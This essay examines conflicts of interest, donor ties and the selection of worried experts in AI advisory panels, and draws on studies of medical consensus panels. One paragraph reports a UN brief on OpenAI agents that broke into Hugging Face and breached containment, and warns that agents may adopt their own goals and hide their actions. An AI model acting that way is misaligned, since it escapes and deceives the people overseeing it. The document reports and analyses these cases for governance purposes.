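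The UN lets company staff sit on its panel and asks them to disclose their interests. Five of its 40 members would clearly fail the EU's test. Joelle Barral directs research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works in a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Maximilian Nickel works for Meta, and another member works for the software company Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, whom Ukraine objected to, works for Sberbank, a Russian bank that trains its own language models.

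When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the list of members in February 2026, he said that all of them would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN transcript. He presumably meant that members wouldn't take instructions from a company that employs them, since people can't be independent, in the ordinary sense, of a company that pays their salary. According to the UN's FAQ, members must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

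The softer rule is easier to defend for the UN panel than for the EU's. It can't investigate companies or impose anything on them, so no company can go to court over its findings. The UN panel also covers the benefits of AI, and someone who builds tools for aid agencies has useful things to say about those. But governments rely on the panel's assessments, so a sentence that plays down a risk could still help a company.

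Disclosure works only if someone acts on what members disclose. Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that member states agree on the conflict-of-interest rules at the IPCC and IPBES. The founding resolution of the UN's AI panel did not settle those rules.

### The argument over donors

The panel's funding was a problem from the start. At the February press conference, a South African reporter pointed out that the resolution required Guterres to support the panel from existing resources, while the UN was warning that it might run out of cash by July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt he could find funds for something of global interest. By the time the preliminary report came out in July, the panel had four named donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder set up.

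A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to how little the panel had said about this money. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had not given amounts or conditions, separated cash from in-kind help, or published any declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust.

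Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling members' interests. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of experts' interest forms. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC collects forms in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to follow the medicines agency, publish the size and terms of each donation, and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. They also proposed that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. Finally, they wanted the UN to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is based in an office with its own policy aims.

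The UN seems to have had more of a procedure than this criticism implies. According to Peter Kahl, who writes the newsletter Governing Silence, officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. He treats this as a good example for others in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). If he is right, the UN panel works somewhat like the IPCC, with checks that outsiders can't see. Publishing the forms would not be hard. Bengio sits on both the UN and EU panels, and the Commission already has to put his EU declaration online.

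Tucker and colleagues disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum was on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the group's funding comes from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, the charity of a Swedish industrial family. Nearly everyone who knows this subject has such ties.

The criticism became more pointed in September, when the British news site Byline Times published an investigation by the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (no connection with the ethnography of AI safety by Ahmed and colleagues). In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

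The allegation concerns people and foundations that put money into the companies and also have links to the panel, not payments to the panel from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its seriousness depends on how large those sums are and how close the links are. Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that it changed a finding. The UN asks members to disclose their conflicts, so it must have expected some of them to have one. But the acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing the declarations, because readers shouldn't have to rely on a journalist to learn which conflicts exist.

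Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel released its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The brief is good evidence that the panel doesn't go easy on companies. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. A suspicious reader could answer that some investors in AI companies also fund research into AI's dangers, and that a warning about very powerful AI fits their beliefs. The brief doesn't show whether donors share the panel's worries.

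A July essay in Tech Policy Press criticized the panel's preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people and firms that make it. Such a definition would suit a company that wanted to avoid blame, but habit explains it at least as well as industry influence does, because most of the panel's members are computer scientists, who usually define AI by how it works.

### One scientist, several roles

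Kahl's criticism concerns Bengio and public money. In April 2025 the British government announced it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report. The government wanted Bengio's team to report to him, and Mila was able to hire them. This may be why Mila supplied more of the report's secretariat in 2026 than in 2025.

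British law required officials to assess possible conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, and they did. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, the minister replied that the law only requires officials to confirm that they have done the assessment.

In the second, more awkward case, Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project is a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. By February 2026 it had £27 million from government, industry and charities and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

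In October 2026 another question in the Lords was about the board's part in funding decisions, how much LawZero received, what interests board members had declared and who had stepped aside. The government said that the board has no role in choosing individual grants, and that LawZero got up to £697,756 over 21 months, as a grant to the organisation for staff and overheads. According to Kahl, the government did not mention declarations or recusals.

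Kahl says his questions are for the government and that he isn't accusing Bengio of anything. The government had publicly announced both the board and LawZero's project. The rule that board members don't choose grants also deals with the most obvious danger, but not with the danger that advisers might shape a fund's priorities before applying to it. The government announced the board on the same day it opened the first call for proposals, so whether members could have shaped the fund's priorities depends on whether the government had consulted them beforehand.

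Kahl's broader point is that each institution checks its own decision and nobody has to check how the decisions fit together. Procurement officials examined a contract, and grant reviewers examined applications. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which covers the kind of testing that the AI Security Institute does. A chair whose institute and nonprofit both receive British money might find it a little harder to conclude that British testing is poor. There is no evidence that this happened, and Bengio would have no trouble finding other funders, but critics of industry grants can't consistently ignore government grants.

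Kahl also wonders whether one appointment leads to the next. When the UK chose Bengio as chair, its announcement listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. The four panels' choices would look the same whether each panel decided he was the best person available or the later ones relied on the judgement of the earlier ones.

### What exclusion costs

One objection to ICCL's position is that people with up-to-date knowledge of frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. The EU's experience partly answers this. The Commission still filled 60 seats, and it can use its legal powers to obtain some of the missing knowledge. After the special meeting in October 2026, members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular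 meeting*. The AI Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached its containment, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. An OpenAI employee on the panel would have needed the company's permission to answer those questions.

The panel can itself ask the Commission to demand information, but the AI Office can refuse the request, and only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the contributors can then see the information. People who have never worked at a frontier company may also not know what to ask. Former employees such as Brundage can help, although his knowledge of OpenAI's internal work was almost two years old when the panel began.

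The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report can't compel companies to hand over anything, so they would lose more by excluding them. The International AI Safety Report gets around this by keeping company staff off the writing team and using them as reviewers. Its writers still depend on what companies choose to publish, a problem that Tucker and colleagues also found in the UN panel's report. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them.

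The second reply is about the people who fill the seats instead. Many experts on frontier models outside the companies work for safety nonprofits, and a few wealthy donors pay for much of that work. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has made grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, all of which have a member on the EU panel. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to safety research.

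An engineer at Anthropic can't join the EU panel, but a researcher whose employer depends on an early Anthropic investor can. The engineer's conflict is clearly worse, because Anthropic can fire the engineer and pays them partly in shares. Safety nonprofits also often call for rules that the companies dislike. The more likely problem with donors like this investor is that they fund people who already agree with them about which risks matter, so several panel members who seem independent of one another hold similar views for similar reasons.

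Extending the ban to nonprofits with such donors would remove many of the people who test frontier models for a living. Extending it to professors with company grants as well would leave mainly publicly funded academics, the group ICCL recommended. Some of these academics are excellent, but a panel of only them would know less about the newest systems, and many would be funded by the Commission they were advising.

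Capping the number of members whose employers share a donor would exclude fewer experts than a ban. The EU allows no more than three panel members from any one country, so that no government's nationals can dominate, but it has no similar limit for donors. It couldn't apply one fairly without knowing how much each donor gives, and the declaration form has no column for amounts.

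## Whether the panels lean towards people already worried about catastrophe

Some critics believe that AI panels are full of people who think alike, because the organisers mostly invited people who already feared a catastrophe. If the critics are right, a panel's concern about catastrophe reflects who was invited more than how dangerous AI is. One way to prevent this would be to cap the number of members who share a donor.

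Defenders of the panels reply that researchers who look closely at how AI systems behave become worried because of what they find, so any well-informed panel will look alarmist to people who haven't done the reading. Lung specialists, they point out, worry more about smoking than other people do, and nobody concludes that health ministries have stacked their advisory panels. This defence may be partly true even if organisers do prefer worried experts, because the experts they pick may still have had good reasons to worry.

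### What the experts had signed

The panels publish nothing about what their members thought of catastrophic risk when they joined, apart from the EU's declarations of past advocacy posts. However, many AI experts have signed public statements on it. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023. Its signatories want the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

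The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures on its extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are probably genuine. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign.

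A stronger statement followed in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). According to a newsletter from the institute, the statement received almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Bengio now chairs one of the bodies best placed to say whether scientists agree, and co-chairs another.

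The 2023 list is a better marker than the October 2025 statement of what people thought before they joined a panel, because it is older than all the panels and commits its signatories to much less. The 2025 statement came after the first full International AI Safety Report and the first Singapore meeting, and it proposes a ban, which someone very worried about superintelligence could still think unworkable.

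### How many had signed

The table counts how many people in each group are on the 2023 list. The last column adds anyone who signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Group membership comes from the lists that the UK government and Bengio and colleagues published for the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report, the lists in both Singapore documents, and the UN page on its panel.

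| Group | People | On the 2023 list | On the 2023 list or a Dialogues statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report writers, 2025 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| International AI Safety Report writers, 2026 | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| Senior advisers, 2025 | 32 | 5 | 7 |
| Senior advisers, 2026 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert Advisory Panel, January 2025 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore planning committee, 2025 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
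| Other Singapore participants, 2025 | 105 | 11 | 20 |
| Singapore steering committee, 2026 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Other Singapore participants, 2026 | 101 | 7 | 11 |
| UN panel | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The total for the other Singapore participants in 2026 assumes that Katherine Lee of OpenAI is the same Katherine Lee who signed while at Google DeepMind.

Only two of the International AI Safety Report's writers are on the 2023 list, David Duvenaud and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both are from the 2026 edition, and nobody from the 2025 edition is on the list. The Singapore committees had a much higher share of signatories. In 2025 everyone on the planning committee except Xue Lan and Luke Ong had signed. Only about a tenth of the other participants had, and at that rate a committee of eight would have had about one signatory.

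Fame explains some of this gap. The Center for AI Safety collected signatures from experts and public figures, and organisers also like to put well-known people on committees. But the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report are about as eminent as the Singapore committee members, and only four of the 24 advisers in 2026 had signed the Center's statement. The Singapore organisers were also unusually free to choose their committees.

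Bengio is the only member of the UN panel on the 2023 list. The other members helped to elect him co-chair, so the UN's selectors weren't solely responsible for putting a worried scientist in charge. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, isn't on the list, but in a speech at the General Assembly in September 2025 she announced a call for governments to agree on "red lines", things that AI should never be allowed to do. The suggested red lines ranged from designing biological weapons to mass surveillance, so her support for the call doesn't show how worried she was about extinction.

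On the EU panel, at least four of the 60 members had signed: Bengio, Miles Brundage, the chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair Nicolas Moës. In all four efforts, signatories are more common among the leaders than among other members, partly because Bengio leads two of the four. The pattern still matters because chairs and committees decide what a document covers.

### What a signature can't show

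Not everyone who signed the 2023 statement expects a disaster. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, wrote within days of signing that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. By signing, he meant only that people should take the danger seriously without panicking. Some newspapers suspected that the company bosses who signed wanted good publicity or friendlier regulation.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argued that catastrophe could come from many smaller harms that build up until society can no longer recover, as well as from a sudden takeover by a rogue machine. Grouping her with people who expect a sudden takeover would misrepresent both views.

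People missing from the 2023 list may still be worried about catastrophe. Neither Yao nor Xue is on it, but both co-wrote a joint warning to governments about extreme AI risks with Hinton, Russell and Dawn Song, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Sören Mindermann, who led the scientific work on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, also co-wrote the warning. A first version appeared in October 2023, before work on the report began.

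Including Kasirzadeh, at least six of the 33 writers in 2026 had publicly treated catastrophic risk as a serious possibility. Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments as AI replaces them. Ben Bucknall co-wrote a 2022 paper on how existing AI could add to existential risk. In 2023 Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that AI systems might cause a catastrophe by seeking power. Elizabeth Seger signed the first Dialogues statement.

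The real number may be higher. Stephen Casper, for example, is on neither the 2023 list nor any Dialogues statement, so his earlier stance counts as unknown by these markers.

Sceptics are harder to count because they have no equally famous statement to sign, and people who think the subject is overblown usually work on something else. Counting signatures therefore covers only one end of the range of opinion.

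### The sceptics who took part

At least two well-known sceptics have worked on the International AI Safety Report: Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor as a writer. When the 2023 statement came out, Narayanan, Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought the people and companies controlling AI were a greater danger than the technology itself.

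In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI as speculative and warn against drastic policies to prevent one. Kapoor remained on the team after publishing that essay, so the organisers didn't require writers to agree with the chair.

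But two people can't represent every kind of doubt. LeCun and Andrew Ng, probably the most famous scientists to dismiss the fear of extinction, are not listed in either full edition of the International AI Safety Report or either Singapore document, and neither is on the UN panel. They may have declined invitations or never received any. LeCun's job at Meta would have been an obstacle in 2025, because Bengio kept frontier company employees off the report's writing team.

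Narayanan and Kapoor had no right to include a dissent in the published text, so their names appear on it with everyone else's, whatever they disputed.

### The International Dialogues

The statements in the last column of the table came from a series of meetings whose organisers never claimed that it represented the whole field. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. According to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the aim is for leading scientists from around the world to work together on reducing the risks of AI. The Safe AI Forum, one of the nonprofits behind the workshop before the second Singapore meeting, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

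| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and more money for safety and verification research |
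| Shanghai, July 2025 | Required safety assurance, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

In Beijing, the participants took their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company bosses and discussed existential risk with them. In Venice, they presented their statement to a group that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Fortune (2024) reported that governments, philanthropists and companies could pay for the proposed research funds, and highlighted the three Turing Award winners, Yao, Bengio and Hinton.

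There is nothing wrong with holding meetings for people who share a worry. The Dialogues were one of the few places where prominent Chinese and Western scientists signed the same text about extreme risk, in both English and Chinese. A problem arises only when many of the same people attend meetings that do claim to represent broad scientific opinion.

Across the first three Dialogues, 47 people signed at least one statement, and 11 signed all three. Twenty of the 47 took part in a Singapore meeting in 2025 or 2026. The overlap continues to grow. For example, Zhou Bowen, who isn't among the 47, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host, and joined the Singapore steering committee the following year.

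The Singapore organisers were looking for shared priorities in safety research, so they naturally invited people already committed to safety. Song and colleagues call the researchers behind the 2025 text diverse. Those researchers did come from a range of countries and employers, but the committee members differed much less on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The people who recur

Bengio's several posts are the best-known example of overlap, but ten other people have had notable roles in more than one effort. The Dialogues column covers the first three meetings.

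| Person | 2023 list | Dialogues statements signed | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | 3 | Chair | Both committees |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | 3 | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Both committees |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Yes | 3 | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Both committees |
| Dawn Song | Yes | 3 | Senior adviser, 2025 | Both committees |
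| Andrew Yao | No | 3 | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | 2026 committee |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | 2 | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | None |
| Xue Lan | No | 2 | None | Both committees |
| Max Tegmark | Yes | 1 | None | Both committees |
| Sören Mindermann | No | 0 | Scientific lead, 2025; adviser to the chair, 2026 | Writer, 2025 and 2026 |
| Stephen Casper | No | 0 | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | Writer, 2025 and 2026 |
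| Kwan Yee Ng | No | 0 | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | Participant, 2025; writer, 2026 |

The famous contributors mostly set direction, while Mindermann, Casper and Ng do the writing. Within four months of the 2025 International AI Safety Report's publication, Mindermann was coordinating the writing of the Singapore document, which drew on the report.

Organisers could assemble a panel that mostly agrees about extinction risk without ever asking what its members think about it. Few people can summarise hundreds of technical papers for ministers, so an organiser with a deadline will call someone who has just done it. Organisers have similar reasons to choose people like Russell, who knows the field, writes clearly and reliably turns up.

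The Chinese members weaken the common complaint that safety panels come from one Anglo-American circle. Yao, Zhang and Xue all work in China, and their agreement with Russell and Bengio is notable because China and the United States disagree about so much else. But the Dialogues had brought these scientists together repeatedly before the Singapore meetings, so they had probably already settled many of their differences.

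### How worried other researchers are

Whether a panel leans towards worry about catastrophe depends on what other researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers in autumn 2023, at about the time of the Bletchley summit. It emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The emails reached 18,459 authors, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

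Respondents gave a median chance of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group answered a version that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust. But a large share of respondents, between 38% and 51% depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

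Still, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but around 70% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

The 85% who did not reply could have changed these results in either direction. People worried about AI may be keener to answer questions about its future, but so may enthusiasts. The survey dates from 2023, so it is a better guide to opinion when the first panels formed than after the incidents of 2026.

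A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently sign the 2023 statement. By that standard, panels that treat catastrophe as a real possibility are close to mainstream opinion. The critics have a stronger case about policy, because researchers disagree about whether to slow down, while the scientists who met in Beijing went much further and wanted to prohibit whole classes of system.

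Counting signatures misses many researchers who worry about catastrophe. The 2023 list contains a few hundred AI scientists, at most a few percent of a population as large as the one AI Impacts contacted, but more than a third of those who replied to the survey saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. On these numbers, a panel of 40 researchers chosen at random would probably include one signatory or none, as the UN's did. The Singapore committees, where six of eight and seven of 14 members were signatories, could not plausibly have been chosen at random.

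### Whether learning makes people worry

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to testing the defenders' argument. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and what they thought of the arguments. He found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

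In Field's survey, the participants least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. But 78% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so concern was common among people who knew little of the theory. Field concluded that these concepts should be explained better.

People who know a field well tend to believe its claims, whether the field is as sound as epidemiology or as unsound as astrology. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. Field questioned people only once, so his data can't distinguish those who became worried after reading from those who were worried before. With only 111 participants, the detailed results are uncertain too.

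Some researchers clearly did change their minds. Bengio has said that he began to take the danger seriously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Both had spent decades building the technology and had strong professional reasons to play down its risks. Their changes of mind support the defenders, but famous converts are an unreliable sample, because a researcher who studied the arguments carefully and was unconvinced wouldn't have made the news.

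The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test in 2023, bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The doubters, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for near-term events that would change their minds, but neither side changed its view much.

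That result weakens the strong version of the learning argument, because the sceptics learned a lot and remained sceptical. It also weakens the case of critics who think a few informed sceptics would persuade a worried panel. The 22 people already had firm opinions, so the test can't show how much a newcomer's views would change.

Selection, in one sense, clearly explains the committees' views, because their members had signed before the organisers appointed them. Panel work therefore didn't cause their worries, though they may well have learned their way to that view earlier. It is less clear how the writers came to their opinions, because most left no public record of what they thought beforehand. A panel could easily find out whether its members' views changed during the work by asking each for a private estimate of the main risks on joining and again at the end, and publishing both sets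 of answers without names.

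## What studies of panels in medicine and other fields found

Most of the Singapore committee members had signed a warning about extreme AI risk before the organisers chose them, but a different committee might still have written much the same list. Testing this would mean giving two different groups the same question and evidence, then comparing their answers. Nobody seems to have done this for AI panels. Medical researchers have done it since the 1980s, because doctors often have to choose treatments that have little research behind them, and health services ask expert panels to recommend what to do.

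### How a panel rates a treatment

Many of these comparisons use a method from RAND, an American research institute. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes it in detail. Research staff review the literature on a procedure and list its possible indications, meaning the types of patient who might undergo it, sorted by symptoms, medical history and test results. Nine experts receive both, and each works alone to rate every indication from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). A procedure is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its risks by enough to make it worth doing.

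The experts then meet, see how their own ratings compare with the spread of the whole panel's, discuss the differences, and rate the list again. They don't have to agree. The staff take the median, which in a panel of nine is the fifth-highest rating. They class the procedure as appropriate for that type of patient if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, unless the ratings are too far apart to count as a shared view.

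An invented example shows how much can depend on who has the seats. Specialists in these two panels perform the procedure, and generalists don't.

| Panel | Specialists' ratings | Generalists' ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, four generalists | 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Three specialists, six generalists | 8, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5 | Uncertain |

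Specialists give ratings of 7 or 8 and generalists give 3 to 5 in both panels, so neither profession's opinions change. The average rating falls only from 5.9 to 5.2, but the median falls by two points because it is the fifth-highest of the nine ratings and comes from whichever profession holds five seats. Replacing a single specialist in the first panel with a generalist who gives a 5 would also change the result to "uncertain".

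The rule for disagreement can also change a panel's verdict, so whoever picks the rule has some of the same power as whoever picks the members. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* reproduces the rule in the method's manual for panels of eight to ten people. Such a panel disagrees if at least three members rate an indication between 1 and 3 and at least three others rate it between 7 and 9. Only one generalist in the first invented panel went as low as 3, so "appropriate" stands. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which one rating at each end is enough, and under that rule the first panel would have no verdict. The i-CONSENT assessment, which rated advice on informed consent in clinical studies, called a recommendation appropriate only if nearly all the panelists' ratings fell in the same third of the scale as the median.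 That rule would make the first panel's result "uncertain".

### Specialists rating their own procedures

*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two nine-member RAND panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain in 1990 and 1991. One panel mixed medical doctors with chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, and the other had only chiropractors. Both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel rated 33% appropriate, against 9% for the mixed panel, according to *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998), a review for the British health service. Those percentages probably leave out indications on which the panelists disagreed.

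A comparison of two panels is a small experiment, however many patients they consider. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports that the chiropractors rated 1,570 indications, but the same nine people made all those judgements. One generous panelist could raise hundreds of ratings. Much of the research in this area has treated such ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

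The same thing happened with other procedures, though. When British researchers asked a panel of surgeons and a mixed panel of doctors about removing the gallbladder, the surgeons rated 29% of indications appropriate and 27% inappropriate, while the mixed panel rated 13% appropriate and 50% inappropriate. For carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck, Murphy and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures, but surgeons are the more favourable group in both.

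Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared members within mixed panels instead of comparing separate panels. They divided the members of five panels into doctors who performed the procedure, doctors in related fields and primary care doctors. The table gives the percentage of indications that each group rated appropriate, as Murphy and colleagues report it.

| Procedure | Perform it | Related fields | Primary care |
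|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on a swollen abdominal aorta | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Coronary angiography (imaging the heart's arteries) | 58 | 45 | 23 |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Cataract surgery | 53 | 54 | 40 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47 | 39 | 31 |
| Coronary angioplasty (widening the heart's arteries) | 36 | 42 | 27 |

Doctors who performed a procedure rated it about one point higher, on average, than primary care doctors did. The gap was widest for angiography and nearly vanished for cataract and aortic surgery. Angioplasty was an exception, because surgeons from related fields rated it higher than the cardiologists who performed it did.

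Kahan and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved towards the panel's first-round median after the discussion. Primary care doctors moved furthest, so they had less effect on a mixed panel's result than their number of seats suggests.

Patients can differ from professionals more than professionals differ from one another. In a 1987 study, two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians each listed the situations in which stroke patients most need to communicate. The two patient groups' lists overlapped by 52%, but the clinicians' list overlapped with the patients' by only 37%. Hardly any members of the AI panels are there because AI has harmed them, although companies and governments have had members or reviewers from the start.

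### Whether the specialists are right

Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may be enthusiastic about their own technique because they know the evidence on it better than anyone else, or because they know too little about the alternatives. Defenders of researchers who worry about AI catastrophe give the first explanation for that worry, and critics give the second. Comparing panelists' ratings can't show which explanation is right without evidence from outside the panel to check them against.

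An English experiment published in 2004 had such a check. The researchers formed 16 groups from 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals, and asked them to rate antidepressants and three psychological therapies for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Some groups contained only GPs, while others also included mental health professionals. Some received a literature review, while others relied on what they knew. The researchers also told some groups to assume ideal resources and others realistic ones, which made no difference.

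Overall, the groups' judgements agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when groups had the review, when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed, and when groups were GP-only rather than mixed. The last finding counts against the assumption that a wider range of professions, or the presence of specialists, brings a panel closer to the evidence. Agreement with the literature is only a rough test of being right, because a panel can have good reasons to depart from published trials. For instance, its members may treat patients whom the trials excluded.

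The broadest review is Hutchings and Raine's *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (2006), which covered 22 studies that compared members within a panel and 30 that compared whole panels. Hutchings and Raine found general evidence that specialty affected judgements, but found no such evidence for any other characteristic. Judgements by panelists from different countries differed, but in no clear pattern. People whose own work would be measured against a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were. Hutchings and Raine preferred panels drawn from several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions.

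The choice of individuals within a specialty probably matters much less than the choice of specialties. In one test of the RAND method, researchers randomly sampled panelists within specialties to form three parallel panels for each of two procedures. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues report that the panels' verdicts varied much less than the decisions of doctors working alone. Murphy and colleagues likewise judged that the choice of individuals within a profession has little effect if the group is big enough. They gave that conclusion their lowest grade, for experienced common sense, and gave the effect of specialty their highest, for clear research evidence.

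New comparisons seem to have been rare since 2006. When Coulter wrote about the subject again in 2016, with different co-authors, they still described the comparison of chiropractors with a mixed panel to show the effect of membership. The evidence is fairly consistent but old, and much of it concerns surgery.

### What happens in the discussion

Some medical panels have to agree on a text, which is closer to what AI panels do. From 1977 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held consensus conferences. At each one, a panel heard experts and members of the public for two days, then withdrew until it had finished a joint statement. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues complain that members felt strong pressure to agree, that dominant personalities could steer the result, and that the text often ended up as the "lowest common denominator". Members could write minority reports, but this went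 against the process's aim of producing one statement.

Observers of six such conferences found that about a third of the members spoke continuously, a third occasionally, and a third very little. Members with higher status and more relevant expertise spoke more. In a separate laboratory study, groups whose members had equal status mostly followed the majority on questions of judgement. When status was unequal, the high-status members had more influence on one of the two judgement tasks. On a problem with a provably correct answer, whoever found the answer tended to persuade the group, regardless of rank. Most disputed questions about AI risk are matters of judgement, so rank is likely to influence what panels conclude about them.

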